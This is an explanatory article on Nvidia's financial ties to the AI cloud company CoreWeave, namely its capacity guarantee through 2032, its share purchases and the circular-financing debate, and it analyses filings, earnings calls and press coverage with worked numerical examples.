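# Nvidia's capacity purchases from CoreWeave and the circular-financing debate

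## Nvidia, CoreWeave and the meaning of circular financing

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. CoreWeave, of Livingston, New Jersey, buys those chips in very large numbers, installs them in data centres and rents out their computing power. A firm whose main business is renting out such computing power is called an AI cloud company, or sometimes a "neocloud" in the press.

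Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, has owned shares in it since 2023, and has been its customer for about as long. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025), Nvidia has also promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave's other customers don't buy, through 2032. In January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of shares. So some of the money CoreWeave spends on Nvidia's chips comes, directly or indirectly, from Nvidia. Critics call this circular financing and suspect that it makes demand for AI chips look stronger than it is.

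### What CoreWeave rents out, and when it has to pay

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips also suit AI models, whose arithmetic splits into many small pieces that can run at the same time. Developers use GPUs for training, in which a model adjusts its internal numbers over large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to users. Large models need thousands of GPUs wired together closely enough to work as one machine. In the *Prospectus* for its March 2025 stock market listing, CoreWeave estimates that a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may take about 600 miles of fibre-optic cable.

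CoreWeave rents out such clusters, along with storage and the software that keeps them running. At the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs in operation. All its GPUs come from Nvidia, and it has little choice of supplier because its customers specify Nvidia GPUs in their contracts, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave gets the finished servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, so the money it spends on chips may pass through another firm before reaching Nvidia.

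The company has grown very fast and has lost money every year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229 million | $1.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Net loss | $594 million | $863 million | $1.2 billion |
| Microsoft's share of revenue | 35% | 62% | 67% |
| Data centres at year end | 10 | 32 | 43 |
| Power in use at year end | about 70 MW | about 360 MW | over 850 MW |

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent on a year earlier. But an analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

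Much of the worry is about timing, because CoreWeave has to pay for equipment before its customers pay to use it. A customer usually signs a take-or-pay contract for several years, about five on average at the end of 2025, and pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. These contracts brought in 98 percent of revenue in 2025, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a collection of excerpts from the company's reports to the US securities regulator. The customer pays over the life of the contract, which may not start until CoreWeave hands over the capacity. CoreWeave has to order servers, lease a building, secure electricity and install the equipment before anyone can run a model on it. If a customer pays in equal parts over five years, CoreWeave has collected 40 percent of the price two years after the machines go live, although it paid for the machines before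 they went live.

Customers often pay some money in advance, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In 2025 CoreWeave's operations brought in $3.1 billion in cash, and it spent $10.3 billion on investment. Lenders and shareholders covered most of the difference. The gap has grown since then. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), the company plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026 and expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion, so it would spend nearly three times its revenue on new equipment and buildings.

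Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, tells shareholders that the company's instinct is to "never outrun our contracts". This seems truer of its spending on chips than on data centres. In its list of risks, CoreWeave says it generally orders only the components it needs to meet customers' requirements. But it also expects to commit substantial sums to new data centres, including long-term power contracts, before it has signed customers for them. And it spreads the cost of its computing equipment over six years, about a year longer than the average contract, so it needs a renewal or a new customer for the last year.

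Investors therefore watch the backlog, the revenue that signed contracts should bring in later if CoreWeave delivers the capacity. Gerut (2025) explains in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* that the backlog consists mostly of "remaining performance obligations", the accounting term for services sold but not yet delivered. The rest is other amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will book as revenue. At the end of 2025, the obligations made up $60.7 billion of the $66.8 billion backlog. By late 2026, the backlog was about $132.5 billion.

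The delivery condition is serious. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre. The customer agreed to a later schedule, so the contract kept its full value and the backlog didn't shrink, but CoreWeave had to wait longer for the income.

### From cryptocurrency to the stock market

CoreWeave's founders set up the company in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation. They began by mining cryptocurrency in a New Jersey garage, running calculations on GPUs to earn digital coins. They renamed the company CoreWeave in December 2019 and launched its cloud platform in 2020. It was still tiny when the rush into generative AI began, with revenue of $16 million in 2022.

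CoreWeave's financial ties with Nvidia date from April 2023. On 10 April the companies signed a master services agreement, under which Nvidia orders computing from CoreWeave by submitting order forms. That month CoreWeave also began to sell a new series of preferred shares at $5.58 each. Nvidia invested that year. CoreWeave doesn't state what Nvidia paid, but the 17,932,460 shares that Nvidia held before the listing would have cost about $100 million at that price.

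Both companies had reasons to want this. CoreWeave was among the first to offer several new generations of Nvidia chips at scale, and early access to scarce hardware was a large part of what it had to sell. CoreWeave tells investors that, in return, it helps Nvidia diversify its customer base. That has some value to Nvidia because its biggest buyers also design their own chips.

Nvidia was thus a large customer of CoreWeave well before the listing. By the end of 2024 it had paid CoreWeave about $320 million for services, more than three times what it had apparently invested. It may even have been the second-largest customer. In the notes to its accounts, CoreWeave attributes 17 percent of revenue in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024 to a "Customer B", in a table that *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* reproduces. Those shares come to roughly $39 million and $285 million, or $324 million in total,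 which is very close to what Nvidia paid. The match only suggests that Nvidia is Customer B, since CoreWeave doesn't name the customer and cash payments don't have to fall in the same year as the revenue they pay for.

Like Nvidia, other CoreWeave backers had more than one role. Magnetar, an investment firm that held about a third of CoreWeave's Class A shares before the listing, also lent it money. In August 2024 a Magnetar fund paid a refundable deposit of about $230 million for computing that the fund's start-ups could use. In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, committed to buy up to $11.9 billion of computing, and CoreWeave issued it $350 million of stock alongside the contract.

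At the end of that month, CoreWeave listed on Nasdaq in a $1.5 billion offering at $40 a share. After the offering, Nvidia held about 5 percent of the Class A shares but only 1.2 percent of the votes. The three co-founders, whose shares mostly carry ten votes each, had about 80 percent of the votes.

In May 2025 Nvidia disclosed a CoreWeave holding worth nearly $1 billion, and CoreWeave's share price climbed for about six weeks. *The Nvidia B-Plot, Featuring Magnetar Capital and CoreWeave* (Heer, 2026) quotes Maureen Tkacik, a journalist at the *American Prospect*, who describes Nvidia as the "mysterious whale" that had kept the listing from failing. "Mysterious" seems too strong, because CoreWeave's prospectus had listed Nvidia's 17.9 million shares two months earlier, worth about $717 million at the offer price. The rest of the holding does suggest that Nvidia bought more around the time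 of the listing. But most of the holding's value was a gain on shares that Nvidia had bought cheaply while CoreWeave was private, so only a smaller part can have been new support. The rise in the share price suggests that investors cared a good deal about whether Nvidia backed the company. The price then fell back, which Tkacik attributes to sales by insiders, above all Magnetar, in August.

### A few customers pay for most of it

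Microsoft has paid for most of CoreWeave's growth. It supplied about 67 percent of revenue in 2025, when no other customer reached 10 percent, and at the end of that year it owed 68 percent of what customers had yet to pay CoreWeave. Microsoft also competes with CoreWeave through its own, far larger cloud business, and CoreWeave warns that customers may build the computing capacity they now rent.

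Orders from OpenAI and from Meta, the owner of Facebook, have made CoreWeave's backlog less dependent on a single customer. In September 2025 alone, Meta committed up to $14.2 billion and OpenAI a further $6.5 billion. By the end of 2025 no customer accounted for more than 35 percent of the backlog, compared with 85 percent for the largest a year before. Revenue has also started to become less concentrated. The largest customer's share was 30 percent in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). As Sean points out, companies often identify such customers by a letter, so the figure doesn't show whether that customer is still Microsoft.

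Relying less on Microsoft also has a drawback, because a take-or-pay contract is worth only as much as the customer's ability to honour it. Microsoft is about as safe a debtor as a company can have. OpenAI is privately held, and CoreWeave uses the OpenAI contract as its example when it warns that younger or private customers may be unable to pay.

### Three questions inside one word

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees one of its customers. The practice is old and ordinary. Car makers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars. Circular financing is a newer and looser label for an arrangement in which a company's money or credit support helps pay for purchases from that same company. The label covers many of the same arrangements as vendor financing but implies that they are suspect.

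A hypothetical example shows where the suspicion comes from. A chip supplier invests $10 in a customer. Backed by that investment, the customer borrows $30 from banks, so it has $40. It spends $30 on the supplier's chips and $10 on buildings and power. The supplier now reports sales of $30 and owns a stake that cost it $10. Before the cost of making the chips, it has $20 more in cash than it started with. The supplier's investment funded at most a third of its sales, and the banks financed the rest.

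People who call this circular may be asking whether the sales are real, whether they would have happened anyway, or who bears the loss if final demand disappoints. The same deal can raise one of these concerns but not the others.

The sales are real if the chips are delivered, paid for and used, but they would be a sham if the supplier were only getting its own money back for equipment that nobody wanted. CoreWeave's purchases up to its listing look real by this standard, because the machines were running and Microsoft was paying for most of their use. Nvidia also provided too little money to fund much of the buying. Its investment of about $100 million and its service payments of $320 million add up to less than 5 percent of the $9.1 billion of technology equipment on CoreWeave's books at the end of 2024.

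Real sales can still depend on the supplier's help. The supplier's $10 investment created no extra sales if other investors would have put in the same money, but it created all $30 if the banks would have refused to lend without it. Accounts can't settle which is true, because they don't record what would have happened without the investment. A small stake may have a larger effect than its size suggests, since a lender can take it as a sign that the supplier will keep providing chips. However, Microsoft hardly needed Nvidia's help to afford GPUs, and without CoreWeave it might have bought many of the same chips itself.

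If the customer in the example finds nobody to rent its chips and goes bankrupt, and the used chips sell for $12, the banks recover $12 of their $30 and lose $18. The supplier loses its $10 stake but keeps the $30 from the sale, so it still makes money if the chips cost less than $20 to make. Take-or-pay contracts shift part of the loss to the final users, who must keep paying for idle machines until the contract ends or they become insolvent. A supplier that promises to rent the idle machines itself takes on some of the banks' potential loss, which gives them more reason to lend. Nvidia made CoreWeave such a promise in September 2025.

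## What Nvidia agreed to buy from CoreWeave through 2032

On 9 September 2025, Nvidia and CoreWeave signed a new order form under their April 2023 master services agreement. CoreWeave disclosed it on 15 September in a filing with the US securities regulator and gave it an "initial value" of $6.3 billion.

Under this order form, Nvidia owes money only for capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to someone else. The deal is therefore a capacity guarantee, and Nvidia may pay nothing, depending on how much other customers want to rent. Many early reports treated it as a sale. Varghese's *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order* described a "$6.3 billion initial order", and *NVIDIA Signs $6.3 Billion Cloud Computing Deal With CoreWeave* also called it an order. Both articles mention that Nvidia must buy unsold capacity, but the word "order" suggests that it will pay $6.3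 billion regardless.

### The terms of the order form

CoreWeave can sell the capacity to its own customers first. Nvidia has to buy any capacity left unsold, even if it has no use for it.

CoreWeave's filing describes the leftover capacity in two ways that don't mean the same thing. Nvidia's obligation arises when CoreWeave's data centres are "not fully utilized" by its own customers, but Nvidia must then buy the "unsold" capacity. If a customer with a take-or-pay contract reserves 1,000 GPUs and runs only 600, the other 400 are sold but not utilized. If Nvidia had to buy those too, CoreWeave would be paid twice for the same machines. The more sensible reading is that Nvidia owes nothing for GPUs that another customer is paying for, even if they sit idle. This limits the guarantee's use as a gauge of AI demand, because customers could leave many GPUs idle for years before Nvidia had to pay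 for any of them.

Nvidia's obligation lasts until 13 April 2032, about six years and seven months after the signing. That is longer than CoreWeave's average customer contract, so many of the contracts CoreWeave had in September 2025 will end while the obligation is still in force, and it will be looking for new customers for used machines.

Nvidia has to pay only if CoreWeave meets requirements for delivery and for availability of service. Its promise covers the risk of too few customers, but the delivery condition means that it doesn't insure CoreWeave against late construction. Within two months, in autumn 2025, a data centre delay left CoreWeave with equipment waiting for a building. CoreWeave's construction in progress, meaning infrastructure not yet in service, rose by $2.8 billion in a single quarter to $6.9 billion. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Nitin Agrawal, the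 chief financial officer, attributed the rise directly to the delay. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, told analysts on the same call that the whole industry was short of finished buildings with power connected.

The availability condition covers machines that exist but don't work reliably. Cloud companies commonly promise that a service will run for a stated share of the time and give customers credits when it doesn't. CoreWeave allows for these credits when estimating future revenue. If its reserved machines broke down often, Nvidia could presumably pay less or refuse to pay.

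The agreement can also end early for a breach, after 30 days' written notice, or for an insolvency proceeding that isn't dismissed within 90 days. Weak demand for AI isn't a ground for termination, so Nvidia can't leave merely because its commitment has become expensive. But CoreWeave's lenders can't count on the guarantee surviving CoreWeave's insolvency.

### Which capacity Nvidia has promised to buy

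The description in the filing could cover every unsold GPU in every CoreWeave data centre. RCR Wireless (2025) read it that way and reported that Nvidia must buy "any unused CoreWeave data center capacity". At the end of September 2025, CoreWeave had about 590 megawatts of power in use and contracts for 2.9 gigawatts, and more than 1 gigawatt of that was still unsold. Its revenue was roughly $10 billion a year for each gigawatt in use. If the unsold gigawatt had come into service and found no customers, Nvidia would, on this reading, have owed more than $6.3 billion within the first year, with more than five years of the agreement left.

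Agrawal's explanation in November was narrower and fits the numbers better. When Michael Turrin, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked about the deal, Agrawal described "capacity contracted and reserved for NVIDIA", which CoreWeave may interrupt and resell to others. If CoreWeave doesn't resell it, the capacity stays committed to Nvidia and CoreWeave books the revenue. On this account, Nvidia has reserved a particular block of capacity, and the most it can owe under the guarantee is the price of the whole block.

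The $6.3 billion is probably what Nvidia would pay over the full term if CoreWeave resold nothing. CoreWeave's accounts support this reading. Under accounting rules, its remaining performance obligations exclude any amount it expects to resell to other customers, but its backlog includes the Nvidia contract. At the end of September 2025, the backlog was $55.6 billion and the obligations were about $50 billion, a gap of roughly $5.6 billion. By the end of the year, the gap was $6.1 billion. Other estimated revenue may make up part of it, but the gap is about the size one would expect if CoreWeave had excluded nearly all of the Nvidia contract from the obligations.

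Agrawal said that the contract was outside the obligations "to a large extent", so CoreWeave evidently expected to resell most of the block. It may have expected Nvidia to pay for a smaller part.

If CoreWeave counted the contract at its full initial value, Nvidia's commitment made up about a quarter of the roughly $25 billion added to the backlog in those three months. The backlog therefore included several billion dollars under Nvidia's name that CoreWeave hoped to collect from other customers. That isn't misleading in itself, because either Nvidia or another customer should pay for the machines. But whenever CoreWeave signs another customer for part of that capacity, it has to remove the matching amount of Nvidia's commitment from the backlog to avoid counting the same machines twice. Agrawal didn't explain how CoreWeave does this.

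Neither the September filing nor the November call gives the price Nvidia would pay per GPU, an explicit cap on its purchases or a list of the data centres covered. CoreWeave promised to release the full contract with its third-quarter results, according to Particle.news' *CoreWeave Rallies on $6.3 Billion Nvidia Backstop for Unsold Cloud Capacity*. Even a published contract may not show these terms, because companies can black out commercially sensitive passages, as CoreWeave did in its contract with Meta.

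The price matters most. If Nvidia pays a fixed rate, that rate works as a floor, because CoreWeave has little reason to rent the capacity to anyone else for less. The rate could be high enough to protect CoreWeave's profit, or it might cover only electricity, rent and loan payments. Intrator's remark that Nvidia will "fully underwrite the economics" suggests that it at least covers the costs, but he is a chief executive describing a deal he likes, and he didn't give a figure.

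The $6.3 billion, spread evenly from September 2025 to April 2032, comes to about $0.95 billion a year. RCR Wireless mentions that Nvidia agreed to pay Lambda, a smaller AI cloud company, $1.5 billion for 18,000 GPUs over five years, or about $16,700 per GPU a year. At that rate, $0.95 billion would rent about 57,000 GPUs. The real number could be much lower, because the newest chips rent for more.

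Spreading the total evenly is a simplification, because CoreWeave can't charge for capacity before delivering it. If the block had come into service only in January 2027, the same total would average about $1.2 billion a year.

An annual $0.95 billion is about 19 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, but only about 7 percent of what it expects for 2026. The guarantee was thus a large commitment relative to the company that received it, and it has become a much smaller one as CoreWeave has grown. (Any later additions would change this, and the word "initial" leaves room for them.)

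### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia has reserved a block of capacity worth $1 billion a year, and CoreWeave spends $800 million a year running and financing it. Both figures are invented, though the first is close to the real average. Suppose also that every customer pays the same price as Nvidia.

| | Others buy 85% | Others buy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers pay | $850 million | $500 million |
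| Nvidia pays | $150 million | $500 million |
| CoreWeave's revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CoreWeave's profit with the guarantee | $200 million | $200 million |
| CoreWeave's result without it | $50 million profit | $300 million loss |

Between the two cases, demand from other customers falls by $350 million and Nvidia's bill rises by the same amount, so CoreWeave's revenue and profit don't change. Someone who looked only at CoreWeave's total sales would see a healthy business in both cases and miss that outside demand had dropped by two-fifths. This is a fair part of the worry about circular financing, and it is why it matters so much whether Nvidia has had to buy any capacity.

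If rental prices fell, other customers might still want 85 percent of the block but pay 30 percent less than Nvidia's rate. CoreWeave could then resell that share for $595 million and collect $150 million from Nvidia for the rest, a total of $745 million. It would collect more by reselling nothing and charging Nvidia the full $1 billion. Agrawal's account covers what CoreWeave is allowed to resell but not how hard it must try, so Nvidia may be exposed to falling prices as well as to idle machines.

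The guarantee also protects the rest of CoreWeave's business less than the phrase "any unsold capacity" implies. Suppose a customer that pays $2 billion a year for capacity outside the block goes bankrupt. Intrator says CoreWeave's machines are largely interchangeable, so the company could perhaps move the block's tenants into the empty machines and hand the whole block back to Nvidia. If 85 percent of the block had tenants, Nvidia would then pay $850 million more a year, leaving CoreWeave $1.15 billion short.

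OpenAI made commitments to CoreWeave in March and September 2025, and Varghese reports a further agreement for up to $4 billion through April 2029. Together these total up to $22.4 billion, more than three times the value of Nvidia's order form. If Nvidia's guarantee covers only a reserved block of capacity, it could offset only part of the loss of a customer that large.

### What each company wanted, and how investors reacted

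Nvidia said it wanted to secure capacity because data centres take a long time to build. According to Bloomberg, it said the agreement guarantees that AI computing capacity will be in place when needed.

Nvidia's earlier payments to CoreWeave show that it does use such capacity, but this deal is an odd way to meet its own needs. CoreWeave may take the reserved capacity away when GPUs are scarce and other customers want it, so Nvidia can count on getting all of it only when GPUs are plentiful and easy to rent elsewhere. A company that mainly wanted computing for itself would surely prefer an ordinary reservation that CoreWeave couldn't interrupt.

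The stated reason makes more sense if "needed" means needed by anyone, not just Nvidia. Having a buyer of last resort makes it less risky for CoreWeave to commit to buildings and power before it has customers for them. The capacity, which runs on Nvidia's chips, is then ready when customers arrive. On this reading, Nvidia agreed to pay for unsold capacity when demand is weak so that more data centres would be built to meet demand when it is strong. Nvidia didn't describe the deal this way, but the terms fit this purpose better than they fit a shortage of computing inside Nvidia.

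Agrawal emphasised a different benefit to analysts in November, saying the deal lets CoreWeave serve smaller customers, such as growing AI labs, that want shorter contracts and can't commit much money upfront. CoreWeave would normally hesitate to rent such a customer 2,000 GPUs for eight months, for example, because it has to pay for them for years and might not find another tenant afterwards. With the guarantee, the GPUs go back to Nvidia between tenants and keep earning money. Intrator added that no one had previously been able to reach this part of the market. This seems overstated, since other firms rent GPUs by the hour, but a company with CoreWeave's debts would understandably find such customers hard to serve without help.

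CoreWeave's shares rose 8 percent on the day of the disclosure, according to Varghese. Particle.news gives a range of 5 to 8 percent and reports that Deutsche Bank put the stock on a list of short-term buying ideas.

Barclays analysts quoted by Varghese called the agreement a backstop and welcomed it because investors had doubted that CoreWeave could fill its data centres with customers other than Microsoft and OpenAI. They also saw Nvidia's additional spending as healthy diversification away from those two. These points are somewhat at odds, because Nvidia spends more under the order form only if CoreWeave fails to find enough other customers. In that case, CoreWeave's revenue becomes more diverse because demand from others fell short. If CoreWeave does find enough customers, they provide the diversification, and Nvidia's guarantee has made it safer to pursue them. The share price rise is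 also hard to interpret, since it could reflect the value of the guarantee itself or just the signal that CoreWeave's most important supplier was willing to support it.

### Whether Nvidia has had to buy anything

CoreWeave's quarterly accounts don't settle this directly, because they don't name customers, but they help narrow it down. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 lists every customer that supplied at least 10 percent of revenue. There were two, at 45 percent and 20 percent of the $2.08 billion total. If Nvidia had been paying for the whole reserved block at the average rate, it would have owed about $240 million that quarter, or 11 to 12 percent of revenue, and would have appeared in the list.

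The smaller of the two listed customers paid about $415 million, much more than that. OpenAI and Meta are more likely candidates, given the size of their contracts. CoreWeave calls the smaller customer "Customer B", a label that apparently referred to Nvidia in 2023 and 2024, but it warns that the letters may refer to different customers in different periods. If neither listed customer was Nvidia, Nvidia paid CoreWeave less than $208 million in the quarter for everything it bought, including any ordinary orders.

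So Nvidia probably wasn't paying for the full block in early 2026, either because CoreWeave had resold much of it or because CoreWeave hadn't yet delivered it. The same report shows that CoreWeave was still reducing its performance obligations, then $98.8 billion, by its estimate of the committed capacity it has the right to resell, so it still hoped to find other buyers.

The market had tightened considerably by August 2026. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intrator told analysts that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out". That could be true even if Nvidia was paying for some of the capacity, because CoreWeave treats the reserved block as committed to Nvidia until someone else takes it.

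CoreWeave's executives gave better evidence elsewhere on that call. Agrawal said several customers were competing for each GPU that came online. CoreWeave had raised prices by about 25 percent across its products in July. It had largely sold out of older chips too, and had recently signed a contract running into 2029 for the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Its business of running AI models for customers, who pay by the amount of text processed, was growing as fast as the available machines allowed. Under these conditions, CoreWeave would have had good reason to take capacity back from Nvidia and rent it out at a higher price, unless Nvidia's rate had also risen.

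The results that followed support management's account, even though executives on an earnings call have an obvious interest in making demand sound strong. CoreWeave forecast third-quarter revenue of $3.45 billion to $3.6 billion and reported $3.66 billion. It had also signed more than $25 billion of new commitments in the first weeks of that quarter. These figures indicate that the company was not relying on the guarantee, which is worth about $240 million a quarter.

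Nvidia probably hasn't had to buy much, if any, capacity to make up for weak demand from other customers. It may still have paid for some reserved capacity, either because it wanted to use the machines or because they were temporarily between customers. CoreWeave hasn't published a figure for such payments in its revenue disclosures or in these explanations to analysts, so the evidence is indirect.

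Nvidia's guarantee could have changed what CoreWeave did even if it was never used. If it led CoreWeave to order GPUs for small customers it would otherwise have turned away, Nvidia sold more chips without paying anything out. Agrawal's explanation in November 2025 implies this sort of effect. By August 2026, however, CoreWeave had raised a loan supported partly by shorter customer contracts, which Agrawal presented as a sign that lenders had become comfortable with them. CoreWeave may have needed Nvidia's help with such customers less than it had a year before, or the lenders may have been comfortable partly because Nvidia had guaranteed some of the capacity.

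The year 2026 isn't much of a test either, because capacity goes unsold mainly when old contracts run out or new buildings open without tenants, and neither was happening on any scale. Agrawal told analysts in August that only a very limited part of CoreWeave's equipment was coming up for renewal. The early signs from renewals are good. In 2025, a customer with more than 10,000 H100 chips, by then a generation old, renewed two quarters early at within 5 percent of its original price. But a five-year contract that started in 2025 won't end until 2030.

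By then CoreWeave will need customers for far more used equipment than it had when it signed the order form. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, puts its property and equipment at $46.7 billion in mid-2026, most of it GPUs, and notes that some investors fear the GPUs will quickly lose value as newer chips arrive. If they do, Nvidia's commitment could cost it the most in the last two years.

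## The $2 billion share purchase of January 2026 and what it adds

On 23 January 2026, four months after signing the capacity guarantee, Nvidia bought 22,935,780 new Class A shares in CoreWeave at $87.20 each, for $2 billion. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the companies signed the purchase agreement and completed the sale that day. They announced it the following Monday, 26 January. After costs, CoreWeave received $1.985 billion.

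IFR's *Nvidia throws US$2bn lifeline to under-fire CoreWeave* (2026) puts the price at 6 percent below the previous close of about $93, so Nvidia paid about $130 million less than the shares would have cost at the market price. Nvidia bought them in a private placement, a sale to a chosen investor without the registration that a public offering requires. Buyers in such sales usually want a discount because US rules limit how soon they can resell the shares, so the lower price isn't necessarily a favour.

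On 15 April, three months after Nvidia's purchase, CoreWeave sold 9,174,311 new shares at $109 each to Jane Street, a trading firm that does not sell chips (CoreWeave, 2026). Jane Street paid about $1 billion in total, and 25 percent more per share than Nvidia had. This is some evidence, though not strong, that CoreWeave could raise equity without its supplier, because Nvidia's backing was already public by then.

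### How large Nvidia's stake is

Nvidia owned 47,213,353 CoreWeave shares after the purchase, according to Nvidia's *Schedule 13G/A* (2026), a form that large shareholders file with the US securities regulator. Subtracting the new shares leaves 24,277,573 that it already held.

Nearly all of those shares seem to come from two earlier purchases. Nvidia held 17,932,460 shares before CoreWeave's stock market listing in March 2025. IFR reports that Nvidia then placed a $250 million order in the listing, after weak interest had forced CoreWeave to shrink the offering by about 40 percent. At $40 a share, that order would buy 6,250,000 shares, bringing the total to 24,182,460, exactly the holding in Nvidia's *Schedule 13G* from 2025. So Nvidia took about a sixth of the $1.5 billion offering.

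Press reports put the stake after January 2026 at anything from 9 to 12 percent. Most of the difference depends on which CoreWeave shares one counts. Nvidia owns only Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and none of the ten-vote Class B shares. With CoreWeave's share counts for 31 March 2026, the division goes as follows:

| What one counts | CoreWeave's total | Nvidia's 47.2 million as a percentage |
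|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 428 million | 11.0% |
| Class A and Class B shares | 532 million | 8.9% |
| Votes | 1,468 million | 3.2% |

Nvidia put its stake at 11.5 percent of CoreWeave's Class A shares. That implies about 411 million Class A shares, slightly fewer than CoreWeave had after the sale, so Nvidia probably used an older count. Fintool gives about 12 percent, which may be 11.5 rounded up or the result of dividing by the 394 million Class A shares at the end of 2025 without adding the new ones. The 9 percent in Techdatorom's *Nvidia invests another $2 billion in CoreWeave, raises stake to 9%* (2026) matches Nvidia's share of both classes combined.

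For most purposes 9 percent is the better figure, because it is Nvidia's share of the whole company. *Nvidia invests US$2 billion in CoreWeave, expands partnership* (Sophia, 2026) reports that the purchase made Nvidia the second-largest shareholder, up from third. But with about 3 percent of the votes Nvidia can't outvote the founders, and it certified to the regulator that it doesn't hold the shares in order to influence control of CoreWeave. Its leverage probably comes mainly from being CoreWeave's only GPU supplier, which doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

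Nvidia's percentage stake has also changed since then. By 30 April CoreWeave had 447.6 million Class A and 98.0 million Class B shares, partly because of the sale to Jane Street. If Nvidia still held the same number of shares, it owned 10.5 percent of Class A and 8.7 percent of the company.

### What the companies agreed and what they hope to do

Alongside the share purchase, the companies announced a "collaboration framework" under which CoreWeave would build more than 5 gigawatts of "AI factories", Nvidia's term for AI data centres, by 2030. Nvidia would use its financial strength to help CoreWeave get land, power and buildings sooner. Nvidia would also test CoreWeave's software, and CoreWeave would be an early user of new Nvidia products.

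Only the share sale was a completed transaction. The companies "intend to" do the rest, and CoreWeave warns investors that these plans depend on further agreements and order forms that "may not be completed" or may have different terms. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice from the law firm that advised CoreWeave, describes the plans just as cautiously. The framework has its own terms and conditions, so it may bind the companies in some respects, but they didn't attach it to the filing. Their announcement contains no spending commitment by Nvidia beyond the $2 billion.

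Some reports described firmer plans than either company had publicly promised. Capacity's *Nvidia throws CoreWeave £2bn lifeline, Huang blasts critics* (2026) says CoreWeave agreed to deploy the 5 gigawatts, and IFR says Nvidia offered to "backstop" the expansion.

The 5-gigawatt target could mean total capacity or additional capacity. CoreWeave had just over 0.85 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025 and about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, including what was in use. If 5 gigawatts is the total it wants running by the end of 2030, it needs to add about 210 megawatts a quarter, less than the roughly 260 megawatts it added in the last quarter of 2025, according to Verdict. IFR, however, describes the 5 gigawatts as extra capacity. If it comes on top of everything already under contract, CoreWeave needs to add about 360 megawatts a quarter, roughly 40 percent more than it added in that quarter.

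The companies aim to use Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave, and this could turn out to be worth more than the share purchase. A developer who builds a data centre for CoreWeave needs a tenant who will pay rent for many years, and CoreWeave has heavy debts and no profits. It already reassures landlords with letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $314 million of these outstanding, mostly to support its leases, and each one reduces what it can borrow from its main credit line. If Nvidia promised to cover the rent instead, the developer could collect from one of the richest companies in the world and CoreWeave would keep its credit line free. The January announcement doesn't specify whether Nvidia would do this, lend money or help in some other way.

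Nvidia can also become less generous before it signs further agreements. In November 2026 Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had helped "select customers" obtain land, power and data centre capacity and would remain "disciplined and selective", according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). Kress was referring to AI cloud companies in general, but because the framework depends on future agreements, Nvidia could apply the same caution to CoreWeave.

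Under the software plan, Nvidia would first test CoreWeave's tools for running large clusters, including SUNK and Mission Control. The companies would then "work towards" including them in Nvidia's reference architectures, the designs that Nvidia offers to other cloud companies and businesses as models for their own systems. This could give CoreWeave a source of income that doesn't require it to buy a GPU for every sale. The plan could also fail at the testing stage, although the companies already refer to offering the software to customers worldwide in the announcement's headline.

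The new products include Rubin, Nvidia's next computing platform, Vera processors and BlueField storage systems. CoreWeave would surely have bought Rubin GPUs anyway. Vera is more interesting because it is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server's ordinary software, and companies such as Intel and AMD also sell CPUs. If the partnership leads CoreWeave to choose Nvidia for parts it could have bought elsewhere, Nvidia gains sales it might not otherwise have made. Nvidia and CoreWeave gave no quantities or prices, so it's impossible to tell how large this effect might be.

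### How the two commitments differ

| | Capacity guarantee | Share purchase |
|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia pays | Anything from nothing to the price of the reserved capacity, initially $6.3 billion | $2 billion |
| When it pays | As capacity goes unsold, until April 2032 | In full on 23 January 2026 |
| Who can withdraw | The agreement can end after a breach or insolvency | Neither company; the sale is complete |
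| What Nvidia gets | Computing capacity | Shares, which may gain or lose value |
| What lenders can rely on | Income from unsold capacity, if CoreWeave delivers it and stays solvent | Cash that CoreWeave never has to repay |

Nvidia can sell its shares, subject to the resale rules, but the buyer would pay Nvidia, and CoreWeave would keep the original $2 billion. A large sale would still hurt CoreWeave because its share price would probably fall and lenders might take the sale as a sign that Nvidia had lost confidence.

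The guarantee and the share purchase help lenders in different ways. The guarantee makes CoreWeave's future income more predictable, which helps it finance infrastructure earlier, according to Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*. The share purchase adds equity, and shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. But losses reduce that equity, and CoreWeave lost $740 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than a third of the $2 billion it had just received from Nvidia.

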